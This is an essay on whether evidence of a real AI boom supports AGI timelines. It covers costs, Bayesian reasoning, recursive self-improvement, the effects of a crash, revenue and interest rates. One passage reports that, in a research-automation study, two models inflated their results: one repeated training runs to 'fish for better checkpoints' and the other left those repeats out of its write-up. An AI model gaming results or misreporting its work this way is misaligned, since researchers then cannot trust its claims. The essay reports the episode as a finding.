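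The 3% figure still leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the results. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and someone has to check which one worked. If a ten-hour task costs $1,200 with a human engineer, two attempts at 3% each cost $72. If an engineer spends an hour checking each attempt, that adds $240, for a total of $312. This is about a quarter of the human price, and most of it pays for the engineer's time, which cheaper tokens would not reduce. The 3% figure also comes from models older than those with the 27-hour horizons that Kinniment and colleagues report.

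### Whether this is an experience curve

A 5.3-fold fall in price each year is a drop of 81%. The price of DNA sequencing, one of the fastest-improving technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, fell 57% a year. Sellers could hardly have cut prices by 81% a year just by accepting lower profit margins, so something in the technology must be improving very quickly.

Nobody publishes a full count of the tokens AI companies have sold, so we can't check whether the fall in cost follows Wright's law. Output has probably grown so steadily that Moore's law would fit just as well.

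Gundlach and colleagues also had only 19 months of prices. If their science estimate held for three years, the price would fall 150-fold, but the confidence interval ranges from 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Prices may also fall unusually fast in a technology's early years, which is one reason they give for finding a slower decline than Epoch AI did.

A second weakness is that the product keeps changing, which internet transit hardly did. Two models with equal test scores can differ a lot in usefulness, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did on Epoch AI's office work. If developers train small models heavily on the kinds of questions that appear in a test, the price of reaching a given score will fall faster than the price of the ability the test is meant to measure.

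Some companies may also sell below cost. Gundlach and colleagues removed free offers from their data, but the data would still include a price that covered only half the seller's costs. Anthropic's accounts are evidence against this, since answering requests took only a small share of its revenue in the first half of 2026. But that is an average for one company, and it could hide losses on heavy users with flat subscriptions.

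The case would be much stronger if someone measured what it cost to have AI do the same real jobs every year, kept those jobs hidden from developers, and included the cost of failed attempts and human checking. Audited costs for individual products would show whether sellers' prices covered them. If AI funding were scarce for a long time and the price of a fixed AI result kept falling anyway, as the price of internet transit did after the telecom crash, investor subsidies would be a poor explanation for the fall.

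## Why a real boom does not establish that AGI is near

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, Anthropic took in $17 billion in one quarter, and the price of reaching a given test score with AI keeps falling. Some people conclude from facts like these alone that AGI will arrive within about ten years.

That argument has a missing step. It needs a premise such as "a technology that people use, pay for and make cheaper will soon be able to do nearly all intellectual work", and as a general rule this is false. Electricity helped to raise factory output, and internet traffic kept growing through the telecom crash while the price of carrying it collapsed. Both technologies passed every test of substance, and neither became a general machine intelligence. (Language models do run on electricity and learn from text on the internet. But nobody in the 1920s could have worked out from the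 sales of electric motors when such models would appear.)

Revenue, users and costs measure how well AI does what customers already want from it, but the timing of AGI depends on what AI can't do yet. A model that writes excellent code but can't manage a project could earn a lot of money for decades.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without being AGI. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thought companies would pay trillions for AI that could really do those workers' jobs. If those wages come to $30 trillion, Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about 0.23% of them, and would be only 2.3% if it grew tenfold. Low revenue doesn't prove that AGI is absent either, because competition might hold the price of AGI far below the wages it replaced.

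### Three hypotheses

Bayes' rule gives a way to see how much the evidence of a real boom should change a forecast. Suppose there are three possibilities: AGI arrives within ten years, AI is a useful but ordinary technology, or the boom is a mania with little underneath. "Ordinary" here includes a world in which AGI arrives in forty years. The evidence is everything that makes the boom look real, such as repeated use, paying customers and falling costs. All the inputs in this table are invented:

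| Hypothesis | Probability before the evidence | Probability of the evidence if true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Useful but ordinary | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Mania | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.61, and dividing each of them by 0.61 gives the last column.

The evidence almost rules out a mania, but it raises the odds of "AGI soon" against "useful but ordinary" only from 0.40 to 0.45. The probability of AGI soon rises by ten percentage points mainly because probability moves from the mania hypothesis to the others. Someone who had ruled out a mania from the start would raise the probability of AGI soon only from 29% to 31%.

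The result is most sensitive to how probable the evidence would be if AI were ordinary:

| Probability of the evidence if AI is ordinary | AGI soon | Useful but ordinary | Mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 68% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 66% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 42% | 8% |

Fast revenue growth is evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that it is more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Ordinary products rarely grow that fast, so there is a decent argument that such growth would be unlikely without AGI being near, but it would be surprising even if AGI were near. If the chance of twelvefold growth was 9% with AGI coming soon and 8% without, seeing it would raise the odds that AGI is near only from 0.40 to 0.45.

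The indicators in the first table also aren't independent, so counting each as separate evidence overstates the case for AGI soon. A useful product attracts users, the users bring revenue, and the revenue pays for work that lowers costs, so most of the indicators would look good together whether or not AGI was near. Each one favours AGI soon over ordinary technology by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Treating seven such indicators as independent would multiply the odds by 1.125^7, about 2.3, and make the two hypotheses seem almost equally likely.

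### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the second hypothesis its best-known defence in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they are not using the word to belittle AI. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the making of products, people's decisions to adopt those products, and the spread of the products through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its methods improve quickly.

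Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, because companies will still have to build products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments will have to change laws. A future model might meet some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, because computing is expensive, some data comes only from the real world, and researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. They admit they could be wrong about this.

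In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs, and criticise people who end the discussion once they have found a bottleneck.

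Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests of it. Their main reason for doubt is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is at least partly a claim about what AI can do, so it bears directly on when AGI will arrive. Most of the earlier argument was about how fast AI's effects will spread. A forecaster could accept that part and still expect AGI in 2030, followed by thirty years of slow economic adjustment.

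In 2025 Patel argued that AI earned so little outside programming because the models lacked some ability that human workers have, not because companies were slow to adopt it. Companies already hire skilled immigrants, who start useful work within weeks of arriving. An AGI should be even easier to bring in, since it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. This argument seems right for much office work, though less so for jobs that legally require a licensed person. If it is right, slow adoption is evidence that AGI has not arrived, but we can't tell from it how long the missing abilities will take to build.

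### Why Patel changed his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Part of his evidence was that AI already speeds up AI research. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. This last figure is the weakest evidence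 because it measures use rather than discoveries.

Patel found progress in mathematics more persuasive. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He concedes that models have mostly proved or disproved statements people gave them, and have hardly ever produced a new field or a deep question. He thinks this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

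One weakness of the comparison is that Lean can check a proof with little computing power, while testing a new way to train a model may take days on thousands of chips. A trial on a small model needs less computing power but can give the wrong answer.

Some of Patel's readers doubted that AI research has clear enough goals. One objected that most of the work lies in turning a vague aim into something measurable that a model can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress in the first stage of training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from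 artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without knowing medicine or law.

That study covered only public data and the first stage of training. A year earlier, Patel had quoted another researcher, Beren Millidge, on the billions of dollars companies spend to have doctors and other experts write questions and answers for the later stages. An automated AI researcher might find a way to do without those experts, but nobody has shown that it can.

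None of these reasons depends much on whether AI sells. Patel says that current models are worse than humans at almost everything. He thinks AI could remain bad at legal work and video editing until it automates AI research, so disappointing sales to law firms would be little evidence against his view.

Other people have shortened their timelines on similar grounds. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes his belief that AI will fully automate AI research as "a reluctant view" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*), though his company benefits when investors share it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster raised their estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly below 30%, after seeing models complete very large programming tasks. A move from 15% to 30% multiplies the odds by 2.4,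 while the evidence of a real boom multiplied the odds by only 1.125 in the invented example.

### A product that can improve itself

Patel's argument is also the best reply to the comparison with electricity. An electric motor does not design a better motor. AI companies sell cognitive work, which is what AGI is supposed to do, and improving AI is one kind of cognitive work. Some earlier technologies also helped engineers improve them, as computers did with chip design, but people still did most of the thinking.

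How much the feedback matters depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Let r be the number of times AI methods double in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If the people and computers devoted to research double g times a year, methods improve by p = r × g doublings a year. Now let AI do the research, so that each improvement in methods also adds to the research effort:

p = r × (g + p), which gives p = r × g / (1 − r)

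The feedback multiplies the speed of progress by 1 / (1 − r). If r is 0.5 and outside effort doubles every year, methods double in efficiency every two years without the feedback and every year with it.

| r | Speed-up from feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.64 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 20 times |
| 1 or more | Progress keeps accelerating |

The middle two values come from rough estimates for OpenAI. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the return on all research effort at 0.95, and attributes about two thirds of it to researchers' labour and the rest to computing for experiments. If AI can replace the labour but experiments still need computers, r is about 0.64, and research speeds up 2.8 times, which would fit ten years of progress into about three and a half. If clever researchers could manage without extra experiments, r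 would be 0.95, and the speed-up would be 20 times, or ten years of progress in six months. Nobody knows r nearly well enough to choose between these values, and the formula also assumes that AI has already taken over the research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree mainly about this feedback. In a discussion that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of runaway improvement in software within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both were assuming a roughly fixed stock of computers, which means that g is zero in the formula and progress gradually slows unless r is at least 1.

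Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, so his longer timeline does not come from thinking AI is hype. At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development down, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. These people all think the technology is real, and better sales figures would do little to narrow the gap between their forecasts.

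*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without practice on them, and that for most problems the practice has to happen slowly in the real world. An AI researcher could invent a better way to learn surgery or diplomacy, but its models would still have to practice. If this is correct, widespread use of AI would help bring about AGI, because each job would give the models more experience. Commercial success would then matter more to AGI timelines than it does on Patel's view, but the timelines would be longer.

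The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the history of electricity shows that AGI must be far away, because AI has a route to rapid improvement that electric motors lacked. But people who rely on it need evidence about how well AI does AI research and how large r is, and the number of people who pay for a chatbot provides almost no evidence about either.

### What a crash would do to AGI timelines

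A crash in AI shares would likewise be weak evidence that AGI is not near. Suppose the chance of a crash is 50% if AGI is coming soon, 70% if AI is an ordinary technology, and 90% if the boom is a mania. Starting from the probabilities in the three-hypothesis table, a crash would lower the probability that AGI is coming soon from 30% to 23%. If the crash plainly had another cause, such as higher interest rates, the three chances would be closer together and the probability would hardly change.

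A crash could still delay AGI by cutting the money for computing. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, a system's time horizon depends on the computing used to train it and on the quality of the training methods. Researchers also need computing for the experiments that improve those methods, so slower growth in computing slows both sources of progress. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

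In OpenAI's own spending projections, the growth of computing slows from about 2028. Under the model, AI would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For tasks that it completes 80% of the time, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend suggests. These dates are probably too late now because they start from the old seven-month doubling time, but the proportional slowdown does not depend on the dates. The evidence for the slowdown is limited, since an important assumption could be tested on only two families of models.

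Not everyone thinks that computing explains so much. If a share s of progress depends on growth in computing, and a crash cuts that growth by a fraction c for T years, the delay is

delay = s × c × T

A permanent cut does more damage, because it stretches all the remaining time by a factor of 1 / (1 − s × c). Here are the delays if the growth of computing halves:

| Share of progress that depends on growth in computing | Delay if the cut lasts three years | Delay if it is permanent and AGI was six years away |
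|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 months | 6 years |
| 90% | 16 months | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 months | 2 years |
| 20% | 4 months | 8 months |

The first row matches the main model of Whitfill and colleagues. The second is close to a version of that model in which the number of researchers keeps growing at its usual rate. In that version, halving the growth of computing slows progress by about 45%. If finding better algorithms takes many experiments, the upper rows are closer to the truth, so Kaplan's view that better algorithms have driven most recent progress does not by itself favour the lower rows.

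Todd points out that share prices can also crash without much effect on computing, but agrees that AI would slow a lot if investment in computing fell and stayed down. The largest cloud companies still pay for most of their data centers with money from their other businesses. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a comment on LessWrong, roughly estimates that the computing behind the best models will grow 200 to 400 times by 2031, and that a bubble might leave it at as little as a third of that, a loss of about a year's growth. Bankrupt owners might sell or rent their chips cheaply to AI developers, as telecom companies did with their fiber, though the chips would soon be out of date.

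The delay may also depend on when the crash comes. If Kokotajlo is right about the feedback, a crash after AI has automated its own research would make little difference, because progress could continue on the computers that companies already had. A crash before then could postpone that automation. If Erdil is right, progress needs a growing supply of computers throughout, so a long slump in spending at any stage would delay AGI.

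## Measurements that would count for or against short timelines

A measurement helps predict when AGI will arrive only if people who expect AGI within ten years and people who expect AI to be a useful but ordinary technology predict different results. If both groups expect next year's models to score higher on programming tests, higher scores wouldn't be evidence for either view.

The date of a measurement also affects how strong the evidence is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 10% chance of doing good independent research in 2026 if AGI is coming within ten years, and a 2% chance if AI is an ordinary technology. A success would multiply the odds of AGI within ten years by five. A failure would barely lower them, multiplying them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. By 2031 the two chances might be 70% and 10%, and a failure would then cut the odds to a third of their previous value.

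| Measurement | If AGI arrives within ten years | If AI is an ordinary technology | Latest reading | What should change a fair reader's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests with checkable answers | Rise quickly | Rise quickly for now | Rising quickly | Little, unless progress stops |
| AI working alone on open research questions | Catches up with good researchers within a few years | Stays far behind, though its engineering improves | Failed on all three questions described below | Repeated success on unseen questions, or failure by the models of 2029 |
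| How much AI speeds up AI research | Keeps growing | Levels off when the human part of the work becomes the limit | About 1.7 times at one company, by a rough estimate | A well-measured threefold speed-up, or two years without growth |
| AI revenue | Reaches many trillions of dollars a year, unless competition holds prices down | Levels off much earlier | Anthropic's is about 0.1% of the world's pay for labour | Growth well past $1 trillion a year, or a plateau below it |
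| Long-term real interest rates | Rise a lot once investors are confident of it | Stay near past levels | Perhaps 2% to 3% | A large rise with no other good explanation |

### AI agents as independent researchers

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method. Each had to think of a new method, test it and write up the results, using 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

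GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%, and the model seemed to have copied older work. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, and random variation between such runs can make a useless method look better. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Researchers save much less time by delegating work if they have to check every claim.

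Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training. They still did not fully match it, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

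The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

The agents mostly lacked judgment. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, based on small tests, and never started again with a new approach. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues repeated this question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

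An AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts in every round of revision. This doesn't show that it can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record. Someone should test AI reviewers on a mixture of good and bad papers. The result could matter a lot, because developers could use a reliable reviewer to score attempts in reinforcement learning, which would make open-ended research more like mathematics.

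Three research questions are a small sample. The human reviewers in the second study knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and that limit might help explain its failure in the other experiment. All these models are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The results are good evidence that AI could not replace AI researchers in mid-2026, but weak evidence about whether it will be able to in 2032.

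### Faster research inside the companies

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. This was the biggest reason they came to expect AI researchers better than the best humans in 2027.

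Such a speed-up is compatible with the failed experiments, because AI can do much of the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the results. If researchers' labour accounts for about two thirds of progress, as estimated for OpenAI, a 1.7-fold speed-up needs about 2.2 times as much labour. AI could provide that by fully automating 55% of the work and leaving the rest to people.

If AI does a share f of the work instantly, researchers can finish at most 1 / (1 − f) times as much. The limit is 5 times at 80% and 20 times at 95%. On the ordinary view, f stops rising when only judgment is left, whereas people who expect short timelines think AI will learn judgment too. Some early evidence supports the short-timeline view. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas are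 promising, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programming vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later, though the first figure came from a different group of employees. METR's second trial implied a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times for the developers it studied, which is probably an underestimate. In a METR survey, people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, though METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt answers that high.

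Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show how such figures become a forecast. They assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, and estimate when AI companies would rather lose their human programmers than their AI. Kokotajlo puts the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the required speed-up at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Here are the dates with other inputs:

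| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 times | May 2029 | Early 2032 |

Starting from METR's much lower figure delays the date by only one to two years. The doubling time matters more, so it would help if companies repeated the same controlled trial every few months, even if every result had the same bias. The forecasters also adjust the model's results for what it leaves out. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

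Google is more cautious about its own models, listing Gemini 4 Argon as below its thresholds for both speeding up and automating AI research, according to FutureSearch (2026). Companies could also report progress task by task. Epoch AI has proposed a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. If scores kept rising only for engineering tasks, that would support the ordinary view.

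### Forecasts written down in advance

People can easily claim afterwards that they expected whatever happened. At the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be a year later, and 421 took part. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
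| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Revenue in dollars exceeded its forecast by the most, while public concern was the furthest below its forecast. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reports in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

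Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The 2025 benchmark results therefore gave neither group much reason to change its mind. Some people with long timelines also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think it means less.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made more detailed predictions. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, graded it by comparing each measure's actual change with the predicted change. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a $500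 billion valuation about four months later than predicted.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing, so the graders averaged by category to avoid giving computing too much weight. A plain average of all fifteen would have been 75%, and the median would have been 84%. By August, the graders put the pace at 70% to 90%.

The scenario and the forecasting model published with it also have figures for the end of 2026:

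| Measure | Prediction | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $55 billion | Ahead: about $68 billion at Anthropic |
| Leading company's value | $2.5 trillion | Behind: roughly $1.4 trillion for Anthropic in November |
| Length of programming task that AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks | Behind: public models reach at most 27 hours even at a 50% success rate |
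| Speed-up of AI research | 1.9 times, for software research only | Probably ahead: 1.7 times, for all progress |

METR has changed its tasks since the forecast, so the comparison of task lengths is rough. The speed-up figure is a guess by METR's staff, while the revenue figure comes from published accounts. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

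Being close to schedule is decent evidence that the forecasters understand current trends. But the scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after AI automates programming, and a forecaster with much longer timelines could have made similar predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a new survey that includes a question on how much AI speeds up research. The answers to that question will test the disagreement over timelines more directly.

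AI companies' own leaders have made bolder forecasts. Todd found that they were a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, while the forecasts of superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, lagged furthest behind actual progress. Events that company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. This is useful for correcting their short-range forecasts, but the same adjustment may not hold for AGI.

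### AI revenue and the world's pay for labour

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Revenue also covers all the work customers find valuable, including work that no benchmark measures.

Fast revenue growth is still a weak signal of AGI, because an ordinary technology can grow very fast while it is small. The forecasters with short timelines did not predict the revenue of 2025 either, so it does little to support their view over the other. The two views disagree about how large AI revenue can become. AGI could compete for most of what people earn from work, while an ordinary technology would run out of customers or useful tasks much sooner.

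The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and workers receive about half of it, so the world's total pay for labour is about $60 trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter was $68 billion. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(60,000 / 68) ≈ 9.8

At the third quarter's growth of 47%, revenue doubles every 5.4 months, and 9.8 doublings take about four and a half years. Nobody should expect growth to continue at that rate for so long. This table shows when Anthropic's revenue would match today's labour income if each doubling took longer than the one before:

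| Each doubling takes | Revenue matches labour income |
|---|---|
| The same time as the last | Early 2031 |
| 10% longer | Mid-2033 |
| 20% longer | Late 2037 |
| 30% longer | Late 2044 |

A small change in how quickly growth slows moves the date when revenue would near total wages by more than a decade, and a few quarters of accounts aren't enough to tell whether growth is slowing by 10% or 20%. AGI could exist years before its revenue came near total wages, so these dates are not forecasts of when it will arrive. A single company might also gain revenue by taking customers from its rivals.

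Revenue could better distinguish the two views once it is higher. Software and office tools well short of AGI could plausibly earn $1 trillion a year, nearly four doublings above Anthropic's current revenue, so both views can explain fast growth up to that level. If revenue passed $1 trillion and kept doubling every six months, the ordinary view would be much harder to defend. If it levelled off at $200 billion while the models kept improving on tests, that would suggest the tests don't measure something employers need.

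The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one of its three ways to forecast automated programming. It finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company reserves for its customers, and someone has to guess how much revenue corresponds to fully automated programming.

### What interest rates would show

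Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, might show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these rates would be high if investors expected this.

Their argument covers both good and bad outcomes. If people expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them later, so they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they also have less reason to save. In either case lenders would demand more interest. A standard formula for the real rate is

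r = ρ + γ × g + x

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of their spending, γ is how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, g at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were sure that g would be 30% instead, the real rate would be 31%.

Investors are uncertain, however, and this weakens the test a lot. Suppose that AI might raise growth from 2% to 30% in ten years' time, and that growth otherwise stays at 2%. With the same ρ and γ and continuous compounding, the real rate on a 30-year bond would be:

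| Chance of the AI boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A bond's payment is worth almost nothing to its buyer if it arrives after a boom has made everyone rich, but it keeps its value if the boom never comes. A 20% chance of a boom therefore lowers the value of a 30-year bond by only about 20%, which is equivalent to adding about 0.7 percentage points to its annual yield.

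In January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either AI would probably not transform the economy for decades, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. Rates have probably risen since. Yields on ten-year American government bonds were near 5% in November 2026. Assuming investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the real rate was about 2.5%. A rate that low is hard to reconcile with investors being confident of explosive growth, but it doesn't rule out that they give it a one-in-five chance.

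A rise in rates would be hard to interpret too. The Federal Reserve has been raising rates, and companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers push them up whether or not AGI is near. Fear of economic stagnation would push rates down and could hide some of AI's effect.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth can affect interest rates differently. If AI brought new goods that people badly wanted, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, a dollar could be worth more to them in the future than it is now, so they would save more and rates could fall. People who fear a disaster might also save in case they survive it. And if AGI arrived but spread slowly through the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, growth might never rise enough to move interest rates much.

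Markets may also be wrong. An investor who expects AGI in 2032 can bet on higher rates, but could lose money for years before other investors agree. The bet is also unattractive to people who expect to be dead when it pays off, or so rich that the winnings would matter little. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, but much weaker evidence that they have good reasons for that view.
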